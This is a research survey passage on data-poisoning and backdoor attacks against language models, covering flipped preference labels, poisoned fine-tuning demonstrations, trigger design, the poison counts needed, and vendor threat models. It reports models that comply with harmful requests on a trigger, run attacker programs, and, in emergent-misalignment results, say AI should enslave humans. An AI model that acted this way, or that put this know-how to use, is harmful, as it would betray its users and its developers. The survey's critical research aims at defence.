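They study log-linear models, a simplified class in which a fixed list of numbers ψ(x, y), called features, describes each prompt and reply. Training adjusts only the weights θ on those features, and the probability of a reply is proportional to e^(θ·ψ(x, y)). Let v = ψ(x, y₁) − ψ(x, y₂) be the difference between the two replies' features. The gradient of the loss is −βσ(−m)v for an honest pair and +βσ(m)v after a flip. The change is

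βσ(m)v + βσ(−m)v = βv,

because σ(m) and σ(−m) always add up to 1, as 0.88 and 0.12 did in the earlier example. Each flip therefore shifts the gradient by a fixed arrow, βv, no matter how far training has got.

The attack then becomes a problem of choosing which preference labels to flip. The attacker picks a target model and computes g, the gradient of the clean loss at that model, which represents the honest data's total pull away from it. They then look for a set of flips whose combined effect on the gradient cancels g. If every feature vector has length at most 1, each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so cancelling g exactly takes at least |g| / (2β) flips. With β = 0.1 and |g| = 20, that is at least 100 flips. Yang and colleagues also prove conditions under which no set of flips of a given size can work, for example when the shifts are small and point in too many different directions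 to add up.

Their tests on SHP used tiny datasets, one of 50 comparisons with 7 flips and one of 401 comparisons with 10 flips. They chose the flips first and then defined the target as whatever those flips would produce, so a solution always existed. The tests show that an algorithm can find a good set of flips when there is one, but not how often a handful of flips could reach a target that an attacker actually wants.

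An earlier analysis seems to suggest that these attacks need more poison. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who adds new pairs to a dataset to impose a complete target policy, meaning a chosen probability for every reply to every prompt. According to Yang and colleagues, the result shows that the attacker must add a number of pairs proportional to the size of the original dataset.

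The theorems for DPO are weaker than that. The number that grows in proportion to the clean data is an upper bound, an amount of poison that is enough. The lower bound, the amount an attacker cannot do without, is roughly

3.6 · λ · d² − n,

where d is the distance between the weights of the target and those of the starting model, λ is the strength of a penalty on moving away from the start, and n is the number of clean pairs. If λ is 1 and d is 10, an attacker with no clean data to overcome needs about 360 pairs. With 1,000 clean pairs the bound is negative and rules nothing out. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They have shown that a large injected set may be needed for a distant target, but not that the requirement must grow with the dataset.

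The two analyses are compatible because the attacker has different powers in each. Nika and colleagues let the attacker invent a pair with any difference in features, but an injected pair has less effect on training as the model fits it. A flipped label keeps its full effect throughout training because it removes an honest pair as well as adding a false one. However, an attacker who flips labels is limited to the pairs already in the dataset, and Yang and colleagues assume that some combination of those pairs is enough for the attack.

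Their flip bound can also grow with the dataset. The pull g is a sum over all the honest pairs, so if these consistently oppose the target, doubling their number will about double the pull and the number of flips the attacker needs. A backdoor is an easier target because honest pairs don't contain the trigger. They should barely pull on the features that represent it, so the poison required need not grow with the number of honest pairs. This would explain why a few hundred examples can plant a trigger while a general change takes a quarter of the dataset. The explanation is still an inference from a simplified model, because a real language model's features change during training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) uses the same fixed arrows to design versions of DPO that resist flips.

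### Thumbs up from an ordinary user

Some developers also train on ratings from their chatbots' users, who don't have to pass an interview or a background check. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what such a user could do with only prompts and votes.

The user cannot write the model's replies, but can ask it to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and then upvote the false one when it comes up. In one test the false statement described an invented animal called a wag. The researchers simulated these ratings, mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones, and trained Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). This method learns from single rated replies instead of pairs. Its loss, averaged over the ratings, is

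1 − σ( f · β · (r − z) ),

where f is +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, r is log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) for the rated reply, and z measures the model's average drift from the frozen copy. A thumbs up therefore makes the reply more probable, even though nobody has compared it with anything.

On multiple-choice questions, the model picked the false claim about the wag 5% of the time before the attack and 65% after it, when the poisoned prompts also included the question. But when asked an open question about what a wag was, the model went back to its original answer, even with 2,000 of 5,000 examples poisoned. With 5,000 of 10,000 poisoned, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was much easier to plant. After 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's solutions to open coding tasks switched off a standard security check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier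 to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it knows.

They also report that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose a fake financial headline 73% of the time, up from 34% with no poison. They think ordinary feedback fails to cancel the attack because it concerns other subjects, which fits the reasoning about honest pairs and triggers above. In the ETH Zurich runs, the share seemed to be what mattered, but those runs used PPO, so each finding may hold for its own algorithm.

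DPO on the same false claims about the wag had much smaller effects, 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable. A provider could also limit how many ratings it accepts from one account, but the simulation did not test this.

### Which harms need the least poison

Most of these models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest has 32 billion. The experiments generally stop after the poisoned stage, but a frontier developer may filter the data, mix in AI feedback and continue with other kinds of reinforcement learning. PoisonBench shows no steady trend with model size that would extend to much larger models. Nobody appears to have published a test of these attacks on a frontier model's full training process, so the rates below are best read as a ranking of difficulty.

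| Harm | Poisoning rate that worked | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak with a trigger | 0.5% of Anthropic's harmlessness data | The full dataset, a trained copy of the model, and five epochs of DPO |
| Praise for an entity, no trigger | 1% of SHP | Control of the replies, and poisoned SFT data too |
| Mentions of a brand or politician, with a trigger | 3% of Anthropic's preference data | Control of prompts and replies, and a susceptible model |
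| Longer answers | 5% of PKU-SafeRLHF | Labels only, chosen with a reward model |
| Insecure code | 10% of 2,000 ratings | Prompts and votes |
| General harmfulness, no trigger | 25% of Anthropic's harmlessness data | The full dataset and a trained copy of the model |

The order is approximate, since several experiments tried only one poisoning rate and each defined success differently. A jailbreak with a trigger needs the least poison, but the attacker must have far more access than an annotator has. For an attacker who can write replies but lacks such inside knowledge, bias towards a brand is probably the harm that needs the least poison. An annotator who can only choose between two finished replies is limited to changes like longer answers. These changes need more false labels and do less damage, but a reviewer would find them the hardest to distinguish from honest work.

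## Poisoned demonstrations in instruction tuning

A false demonstration gives an annotator more power over a model than a false label does, because the annotator writes the exact words the model learns to produce instead of only choosing which of two answers it should prefer. In one experiment, fewer than 100 false demonstrations in a set of 100,000 examples planted a backdoor in the model.

Supervised fine-tuning makes every token of a demonstrated answer more probable, so whoever writes a 200-token answer sets 200 training targets. Training raises each target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token, so it raises the least likely tokens the most.

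Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord can keep the deposit to repaint the walls, and the model begins its answer with "No" 90% of the time and "Yes" 2% of the time. Training on an honest demonstration that begins with "No" pushes the model toward that word with a strength of 0.10, which is one minus the word's probability. For a false demonstration that adds "velquist" to the question and begins with "Yes", the push is 0.98, nearly ten times as strong. Honest demonstrations still train the model to answer "No" to ordinary questions, so it can fit both kinds by giving the false answer only when it sees "velquist".

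An attacker who writes poisoned demonstrations also runs a greater risk of detection than one who falsifies preference labels, because a reviewer can read a false answer and may recognise it as false, while a preference label contains no text to read. Much of the research is therefore about how few examples an attacker needs and how innocent they can look.

### The attacks of 2023

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, made a model misclassify texts that mentioned James Bond. They fine-tuned Tk-Instruct, a family of open models with up to 11 billion parameters, on ten sentiment or toxicity tasks, with about 500 examples per task. They spread 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training data, over five of the tasks. Each poisoned example paired a negative sentence about Bond with a positive label. The 3-billion-parameter model then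 misclassified 92.8% of negative texts about Bond on 13 tasks that were not in its training data.

The attack also worked, though less well, when every label was correct. For this version, Wan and colleagues selected positive sentences that named Bond several times and that another model tended to classify as negative. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with such examples, yet 100 of them produced an error rate of 55.6%, and 400 raised it to 77.6%.

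The model went through its training data ten times, so 100 examples meant 1,000 exposures. After two passes, the false labels misled it 21.4% of the time. Larger models were easier to poison in this test, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treats such findings as a new concern about the trend towards larger models. But Wan and colleagues also tried to worsen performance on any task that mentioned the trigger, and in that test the largest model lost less than the smallest, an average of 25 points compared with 37.

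These answers were mostly single words. AutoPoison, a method from *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), produces the fluent replies expected of a chatbot. The attacker asks another language model to answer an ordinary question and mention McDonald's, then pairs the answer with the original question alone. The researchers poisoned between 1% and 10% of a set of 52,000 examples. Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters mentioned the brand in unrelated answers, more often when more of the data was poisoned, and one suggested a McDonald's-themed dinner party. Another version taught models to refuse harmless questions and give plausible excuses.

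AutoPoison has no trigger, so the brand can turn up in answers on any subject. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, limited the effect to a chosen subject. They wanted a model to answer questions about Joe Biden as if the user had added "Describe Joe Biden negatively." They generated questions about Biden, had an OpenAI model answer them with a similar instruction attached, and removed the instruction before training. The subject is the trigger, so users who ask about it set off the attack without knowing.

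Yan and colleagues replaced 52 of the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca 7B with poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 40%. A rate of 0.05% raised it to 26%, and a rate of 1% raised it to only 44.5%, probably because some questions leave little room for an opinion. The AutoPoison attack had a smaller effect, reaching 10.5% at the 1% rate, because its poisoned examples were about random subjects.

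The effect also depended on the subject. At a 1% poisoning rate, negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%, but negative answers about abortion rose only from 10% to 32%. Yan and colleagues suspect that the model is easier to steer on subjects that appeared less often in its pretraining data. Making the model insert a harmless line into its Python code took at least 260 poisoned examples.

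### A nearly constant number of examples

These studies used small models that are now several generations old, and none of them tested how well the attack worked as the amount of clean data grew. Researchers usually reported the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large developers seem safer. If an attack needs to poison 0.1% of the data, the attacker must write a hundred times as much poison for a developer with a hundred times as much data.

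Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used 20 tokens per parameter, so the smallest models trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger "SUDO", then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

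Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p over the tokens of a reply, where p is each token's probability. A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to picking blindly among 50 equally likely tokens at every step, and they counted a rise of 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

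This result matters most for text that an attacker can post on public platforms. The fine-tuning experiments are closer to what an annotator could do. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ordinary instructions mixed with demonstrations of harmful requests. Half of the harmful requests ended with a trigger of three Latin-sounding words and were followed by compliant answers. The other half had no trigger and were followed by refusals.

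The total size of the dataset varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but the success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned ones. One model, which trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that lacked it. The researchers also fitted a formula to the Llama results,

attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k),

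where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so it is best to trust the trend and not the exact numbers.

They repeated the work with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, again with datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch from English to German after the trigger more than 80% of the time. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, mattered far more than the amount of clean data. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

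| Training | Model | Planted behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch | Four sizes, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish | 250 documents worked at every size, 100 did not |
| Resumed pretraining | Pythia 6.9B | Switch to German | Similar success for the same number of poisoned examples, at rates from 0.1% to 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Compliance with harmful requests | 96% success with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 |
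| Fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Compliance with harmful requests | Number of poisoned examples again decisive, but higher than for Llama |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switch to German | Over 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples |

This is probably because ordinary examples don't contain the trigger and so do little to weaken the backdoor, as with preference data. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. In the Llama experiment, however, only the ordinary instructions grew a hundredfold, while the number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples. A real developer with 100,000 demonstrations would probably include many more refusals, which might make a jailbreak harder to plant.

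Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours. They did not try to make a model write insecure code, adopt a false belief, or take a harmful action as an agent in a particular situation. They also did not test a jailbreak in pretraining, because a model at that stage continues harmful text anyway, so the backdoor would show only after safety training. They suggest that more complex behaviours might need more data. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models. The experiments did not follow a backdoor through a developer's full training process, and later training on clean data often weakened the backdoors.

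### What a fixed count means for a large buyer

Suppose two companies buy demonstrations from annotators who write 500 each, and one annotator in a thousand is hostile. The smaller buyer buys 10,000 demonstrations from 20 annotators, and the larger one buys 1,000,000 from 2,000 annotators.

| | Small buyer | Large buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples needed, if the attack takes 1% of the data | 100 | 10,000 |
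| Poisoned examples needed, if the attack takes 100 examples | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one hostile annotator | 2% | 86% |

If the attack requires poisoning 1% of the data, the large buyer is quite safe. An attacker would need the entire output of 20 annotators, and the buyer has probably hired only about two hostile ones, who may not know each other. If 100 examples are enough, one hostile annotator could do it by falsifying a fifth of their work, and the large buyer has probably hired at least one. Buying more data then increases the danger, because hiring more annotators makes it more likely that one is hostile.

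The poison is also harder to find by chance in the larger set. If 10,000 of the large buyer's demonstrations are poisoned and it checks a random 1% of the set, it would expect to find 100 poisoned examples. If only 100 are poisoned, it would expect to find one, with a 37% chance of finding none.

An attacker who writes demonstrations may still need as much time as one who falsifies labels. One Mercor project allowed three and a half hours for each demonstration, and at that rate 100 would take 44 eight-hour days. The 2,126 false labels in the ETH Zurich experiment would take about 30 days. Simpler demonstrations are quicker to write, and an attacker could get a chatbot to help.

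Anthropic argues that the finding is of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty was always getting their text into the training data, not producing enough of it. That seems right for someone who posts a web page and hopes that a developer collects it. Annotators face much less of this difficulty, since the vendor pays them for text that it intends to deliver. Souly and colleagues mention that adversaries could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than the feasibility of web poisoning.

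### Backdoors without harmful text

The Llama demonstrations contained harmful answers, which a content filter might catch. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) used none. Each poisoned example was a request that a model normally refuses, with a single trigger word such as "xylophone" added and only "Sure" as the answer. As in the previous experiment, the dataset included an equal number of refusals of requests without the trigger. With ordinary instructions mixed in, it had 1,000 to 10,000 examples in total.

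With about 50 of these examples, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters learned to begin almost every reply to a triggered request with "Sure". In 60% to 80% of cases they then gave the harmful answer, although the fine-tuning data contained no such answers. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the rate without the trigger stayed below 15%. The number of poisoned examples needed barely changed with the size of the dataset.

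The probability of a harmful reply is roughly

P("Sure" | request and trigger) × P(harmful continuation | request, trigger and "Sure").

The demonstrations raise the first factor to nearly 1. The second comes from what the model had already learned about how replies beginning with "Sure" usually continue.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also learned to say "Sure", but stopped after that word. Tan and colleagues think that its stronger safety training had separated agreeing from answering. A simpler possibility is that GPT-3.5 copied the poisoned demonstrations more exactly, since each ended after one word. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

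When Tan and colleagues attached the trigger only to harmless requests, the attack became much weaker. With more than 150 poisoned examples, the smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to about 20% of triggered requests, compared with 5% of requests without the trigger. The stronger version gives every dangerous request the same one-word reply, which would look odd to a vendor that expects careful expert answers. That version is better suited to a large, cheap dataset checked mainly with automatic filters.

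The trigger can also be harder to spot. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, May 2026) describes an attack in which a third-party data provider uses the emotional tone of a request as the trigger. A language model rewrites ordinary instructions in, for example, an angry and impatient style, making eight attempts at each. The attacker keeps the attempt closest in meaning to the original and replaces the answer with a fixed reply of their choice.

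Liu and colleagues poisoned 364 of about 36,400 instructions, or 1%. Four open models with about 7 billion parameters then gave the attacker's reply to more than 99% of emotional requests. When the researchers rewrote the requests again to remove the emotion, the rate fell to zero. A defender can't search for a single word, because each request expresses the emotion differently.

They also conclude that surface features such as capital letters and emoji cannot set off the backdoor by themselves, but their results contradict this. Neutral requests with added capitals, repeated punctuation and emoji triggered it 45% of the time on average, and 66% of the time in one model. Tone was clearly the main trigger, since requests with the right tone but none of these features still set off the backdoor 93% of the time, but a filter for these features might catch some of the poisoned data.

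An emotional trigger is also hard for the attacker to keep secret. Anyone who gets angry at a chatbot could set it off, and the developer would soon hear that the model gives every angry user the same reply. A slight change in the quality of the model's advice would be less obvious, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

A few hundred poisoned examples are not always enough. In the same study, Liu and colleagues also tried an older method that put the letters "mn" at a random place in each poisoned instruction. At the same 1% rate, it worked in no more than 1% of tests on the four models. The number of examples needed evidently depends on the trigger, the behaviour and the training method, even if it changes little with the amount of clean data.

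### When narrow examples change a model broadly

In most of these attacks, the model misbehaves in roughly the way its demonstrations showed. Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that the misbehavior can extend far beyond the demonstrations. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the answer did not mention.

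The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. Some of its answers included dangerous advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from the original GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment because nothing in the training data expressed such views.

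Models trained on secure code did not change like this, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flaws in the code therefore don't explain the result on their own. One plausible explanation is that the model learned to behave like an assistant that secretly harms its users, and applied this outside programming.

A hostile supplier could use this to damage a model broadly with examples that contain no offensive text. If the examples have no trigger, the developer would probably notice the damage, because the model says alarming things in ordinary conversation. But Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger, and these models gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. A developer who tested such a model without the trigger could miss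 the problem.

A careless supplier is less likely to have the same effect. All 6,000 answers in the main experiment were flawed, and the effect was much weaker with only 500 different examples. A vendor whose programmers make security mistakes in 5% of their work delivers 19 sound answers for each flawed one. The finding that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough, whatever the size of the dataset, probably doesn't apply here, because the mistakes have no trigger and the sound answers directly oppose them. The context of the mistakes doesn't reduce the risk, though, because a programmer who overlooks a flaw doesn't mention it, so the demonstration looks just like a deceptive one.

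Careless errors are more dangerous when they are concentrated on one subject. If one contractor writes all 60 demonstrations about a country's inheritance tax and gets the same rule wrong every time, the subject works much like a trigger, since few other examples in the dataset contradict the error. Yan and colleagues changed a model's answers about Biden with only 52 examples, which would have had the same effect if someone had written them by mistake.

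Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that fine-tuning on entirely benign examples can weaken a model's safety training. An unpoisoned Llama model that Souly and colleagues used for comparison also got worse after fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples. Its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%, partly because it had trouble giving its answer as a letter. It also refused 29% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 6%. A developer whose model gets worse after a new delivery of demonstrations therefore can't conclude that anyone tampered with them.

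## Poisoning two training stages at once

A vendor that sells demonstrations often sells preference labels too, and a developer usually trains on both, one after the other. The experiments described so far mostly poisoned one kind of data, or poisoned both without measuring how much each contributed. In June 2026, Sanderson and colleagues varied the poison in each separately. They found that with DPO, false demonstrations that had no lasting effect by themselves still reduced the number of false labels an attacker needed. With PPO, the backdoor took hold only when both kinds of data were poisoned.

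### One trigger in two datasets

The researchers used four open-weight models: Llama 3 8B and the 1.7B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3. Every run began with SFT on 24,500 demonstrations, made up of 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. They poisoned a refusal example by adding the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. For the preference stage, they swapped labels at random, as Rando and Tramèr had done, on the same Anthropic harmlessness comparisons, with this sentence as the trigger.

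The experiments cover three pipelines: SFT then DPO, SFT then PPO, and SFT then DPO then PPO. The paper counts the poison at each stage as a separate attack. Its term "single-attacker illusion" means that poison at one stage looks harmless when tested alone, and does not refer to the number of people involved. In most of the experiments, a single adversary plants the same trigger at every stage. A smaller test has separate adversaries who use different triggers and know nothing about one another.

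The researchers measured attack success by reading each finished model's replies to 250 harmful requests containing the trigger. They counted "I'm here to help with that request" as a success, so the rates measure willingness to comply better than they measure how much dangerous information the model gave.

### Fewer false labels with DPO

Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough for a success rate above 90% immediately after SFT. A clean round of DPO or PPO then brought the rate close to zero in all four models. The table shows the results for Qwen3 1.7B with and without poisoned DPO data. The counts assume the researchers used all 42,537 comparisons.

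| Poisoned refusals | Poisoned preference pairs | Sum of the two rates | Poisoned examples in total | Success after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | None | 4% | 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (638) | 1.5% | 638 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% (850) | 2% | 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% (22) | 1% (425) | 1.5% | 447 | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (212) | 2.5% | 302 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues add the two rates into one budget, which is misleading because they are shares of different datasets. One per cent of the refusals is 45 examples, while one per cent of the preference pairs is 425. They describe the attack in the last row as having a larger total budget than the one above it but a lower success rate, yet it used about a third fewer poisoned examples. The first rate is a share of the refusals alone, so 22 poisoned refusals count as 0.5% although they are only 0.09% of the SFT data.

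Splitting the poison across both stages still seems to require fewer poisoned examples. Compared with poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone, 22 demonstrations replaced 213 pairs, and the model complied with all 250 test requests instead of 232. The researchers report no repeated runs for these figures, so some of that difference could be chance. Whether an attacker would save any work depends on the project. At 419 seconds per comparison, 213 pairs take about 25 hours, so the 22 false demonstrations save time only if each takes less than about 68 minutes. They would save time on a project that collects simple refusals, but not on one like Mercor's, which allowed three and a half hours per demonstration.

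The poisoned demonstrations achieved nothing when DPO was clean, so "additive", the paper's word for the two effects, doesn't quite fit. The demonstrations seem instead to have prepared the model for the false labels. A model that already complies when it sees the trigger needs only enough poisoned pairs to keep it from unlearning that behavior, and success did rise faster during training when the researchers split the poison between the two stages.

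The reason clean DPO removed the SFT backdoor so thoroughly is less obvious. Ordinary data usually does little to weaken a backdoor, but most of Anthropic's comparisons involve harmful requests, so tens of thousands of comparisons train the model against the behaviour the attacker planted. The trigger was also an ordinary sentence, which the model may have learned to ignore more easily than a strange word. Souly and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained backdoored models on examples that directly opposed the planted behaviour. About 100 of these examples cut the success rate of a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and such training cut it almost to zero in Pythia 6.9B.

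Even when only the preference data is poisoned, the amount of poison needed varies between studies. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip a random 4–5% of the dataset to poison Llama 2 7B with DPO, while Sanderson and colleagues needed 1.5–2% of the same dataset. Part of the difference may be that Pathmanathan and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, while Sanderson and colleagues updated the whole model during DPO.

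### Why PPO needed both

If PPO reached the exact optimum of its objective, with the model after SFT as the frozen copy π₀, the probability of a reply y to a prompt x would be proportional to

π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

If the model can only comply or refuse, PPO multiplies the odds of complying by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the score for complying minus the score for refusing. The table uses the experiment's β of 0.3 and invented values for the rest.

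| Poisoned data | Complies with trigger before PPO | Score gap | Complies after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs only | 0.1% | +1 | 2.7% |
| Demonstrations only | 90% | −2 | 1.1% |
| Both | 90% | +1 | 99.6% |

In the first row, the reward model scores harmful replies higher, but the language model almost never writes one. In the second row, the language model writes them often, and training with an unpoisoned reward model teaches it to stop. PPO training doesn't reach the optimum, but its result also depends on the starting model.

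In the experiments, the larger models followed this pattern. Llama 3 8B's replies to prompts with and without the trigger differed in harmfulness only when both datasets were poisoned. With 5% of the preference pairs (2,126) poisoned, 22 poisoned demonstrations were enough to produce a clear difference, and adding more poisoned demonstrations widened it.

Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack completely, even with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. The paper contradicts this in a grid of PPO success rates, captioned as Qwen3 1.7B, in which the combined attack largely works. The grid probably belongs to Llama 3 8B or another of the larger models. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to carry the backdoor through PPO, but one resistant model is weak evidence for a threshold. PPO also trained only a small set of added weights, unlike DPO, so the algorithms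 alone may not explain the difference between the two pipelines.

Similarly, in an older experiment with best-of-N training, Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their attack succeeded in every run where the model, after SFT, already mentioned the chosen brand or group in the intended tone in more than 5.3% of its replies. They concluded that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean model already mentions about that often. A clean model might mention Coca Cola that often on some datasets, but it should give detailed answers to dangerous requests less often than that.

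### A clean stage in between

In the three-stage pipeline, a clean round of DPO largely blocked the SFT backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 5% of the reward model's data in every run and varied whether the demonstrations and the DPO data were poisoned. When they poisoned the demonstrations but left DPO clean, Llama 3 8B had mostly lost the backdoor by the time PPO began, and the poisoned reward model did not restore it. When they poisoned the DPO data, the backdoor survived into PPO, with or without poisoned demonstrations. Qwen3 8B behaved similarly. This fits the formula, because π₀ is now the model after DPO, and a clean round of DPO makes that model refuse again.

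The result weakens the paper's claim that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor rather than eliminating it. The evidence for this claim comes from two-stage runs in which poisoned preference data directly followed SFT. The backdoor never went through clean preference training in those runs, so the false labels may have preserved it rather than revived it. The three-stage pipeline is the better test of revival, and revival mostly failed there.

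A clean DPO stage does not remove every backdoor, though. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They intended the poison to make an agent download and run an attacker's program whenever a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic". The attack's success rate was 92.0% after clean SFT, 91.3% after clean DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

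Those percentages come from more lenient scoring than the ones in the Sanderson experiments. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a single bad command as a success, so an agent that issued the command once in 13 attempts would score about 92%. But DPO barely changed the rate, even though its data also came from Anthropic's safety comparisons. The most likely reason is that those comparisons concern harmful conversation and have almost nothing to do with shell commands. Hu and colleagues also planted their backdoor in pretraining, with roughly 100 million tokens of poison, while Sanderson and colleagues used a few dozen demonstrations. Either difference could explain why only the backdoor in the Hu experiments survived.

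Other clean stages have had mixed effects. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that clean fine-tuning cut the success rate of a coding agent's backdoor from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and that later reinforcement learning left most of what remained in place. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) found that clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a dormant backdoor, raising its success rate from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98% on prompts like those in training.

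### The conflict with the ETH Zurich result

Rando and Tramèr's Zurich experiment also poisoned two stages, which probably explains how 5% of the labels could suffice if preference poison alone does almost nothing under PPO. They used the preferred reply from each comparison as an SFT demonstration, so at a 5% poisoning rate, the 2,126 swapped pairs also supplied 2,126 harmful demonstrations containing the trigger. That is more than 20 times as many as the 90 in Sanderson and colleagues' main PPO runs. Rando and Tramèr's reward models also started from the poisoned SFT models.

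The published Zurich figures are thus compatible with the 2026 ones. The 2026 figures conflict instead with Rando and Tramèr's claim that the attack also works with clean SFT data, for which they give no figures. Qwen3 1.7B is a poor test of that claim because it resisted PPO attacks even with poisoned demonstrations. The Llama 3 8B result is a better reason to doubt it.

The claim could still be true of the Llama 2 models that Rando and Tramèr used. Sanderson and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of firm refusals. Anthropic's preferred replies are often much weaker refusals, because each is only the better of two replies. In one pair, a person asks how to ambush Joe Biden, and the preferred reply says it doesn't know and asks how it could be done. A model trained on such replies would probably comply with some harmful requests even without poison. In the formula above, raising the starting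 rate from 0.1% to 5% raises the final rate from 2.7% to about 60% with the same reward model. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that repeats the Zurich attack with clean SFT data and varies how firmly the model refuses before PPO.

Until someone does, the 5% threshold is best read as the requirement for an attacker whose preference data also goes into SFT. The same caution applies to newer work such as *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used angry language as a trigger for harmful answers and also fed its poisoned preference data into both SFT and DPO. A developer that uses each purchased dataset for only one stage would probably be harder to attack than such studies suggest.

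### Buying from one vendor, testing in parts

If a developer gets demonstrations and preference labels from the same vendor, an intruder there could plant one trigger in both. In the Qwen3 1.7B experiment, that took 447 of about 67,000 examples, or 0.7%. An ordinary annotator would find it harder, because they would have to get onto both projects and the preference project would have to let them write prompts.

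Using separate vendors helps more with PPO than with DPO. Suppose each vendor has a 2% chance of a serious compromise, the two risks are independent, and the same attacker is responsible whenever both occur. If the attack needs poison in both datasets, as it did under PPO, separate vendors reduce the risk from 2% to 0.04%. Under DPO, the risk stays at about 2%, because an intruder at the preference vendor can succeed alone with 850 poisoned pairs. The risks may not be independent, since the LiteLLM release that led to the Mercor breach affected many companies at once.

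Poisoning both stages is less of a worry when the two attackers are unconnected. Sanderson and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 45 poisoned SFT demonstrations with one trigger and 425 poisoned DPO pairs with another. A clean reward model, which gives lower scores to more harmful replies, scored the replies 1.14 on average without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Replies were no more harmful with both triggers than with the DPO trigger alone. Under PPO, with 3% of the pairs poisoned, neither trigger had much effect, but the successful joint attack used 5%.

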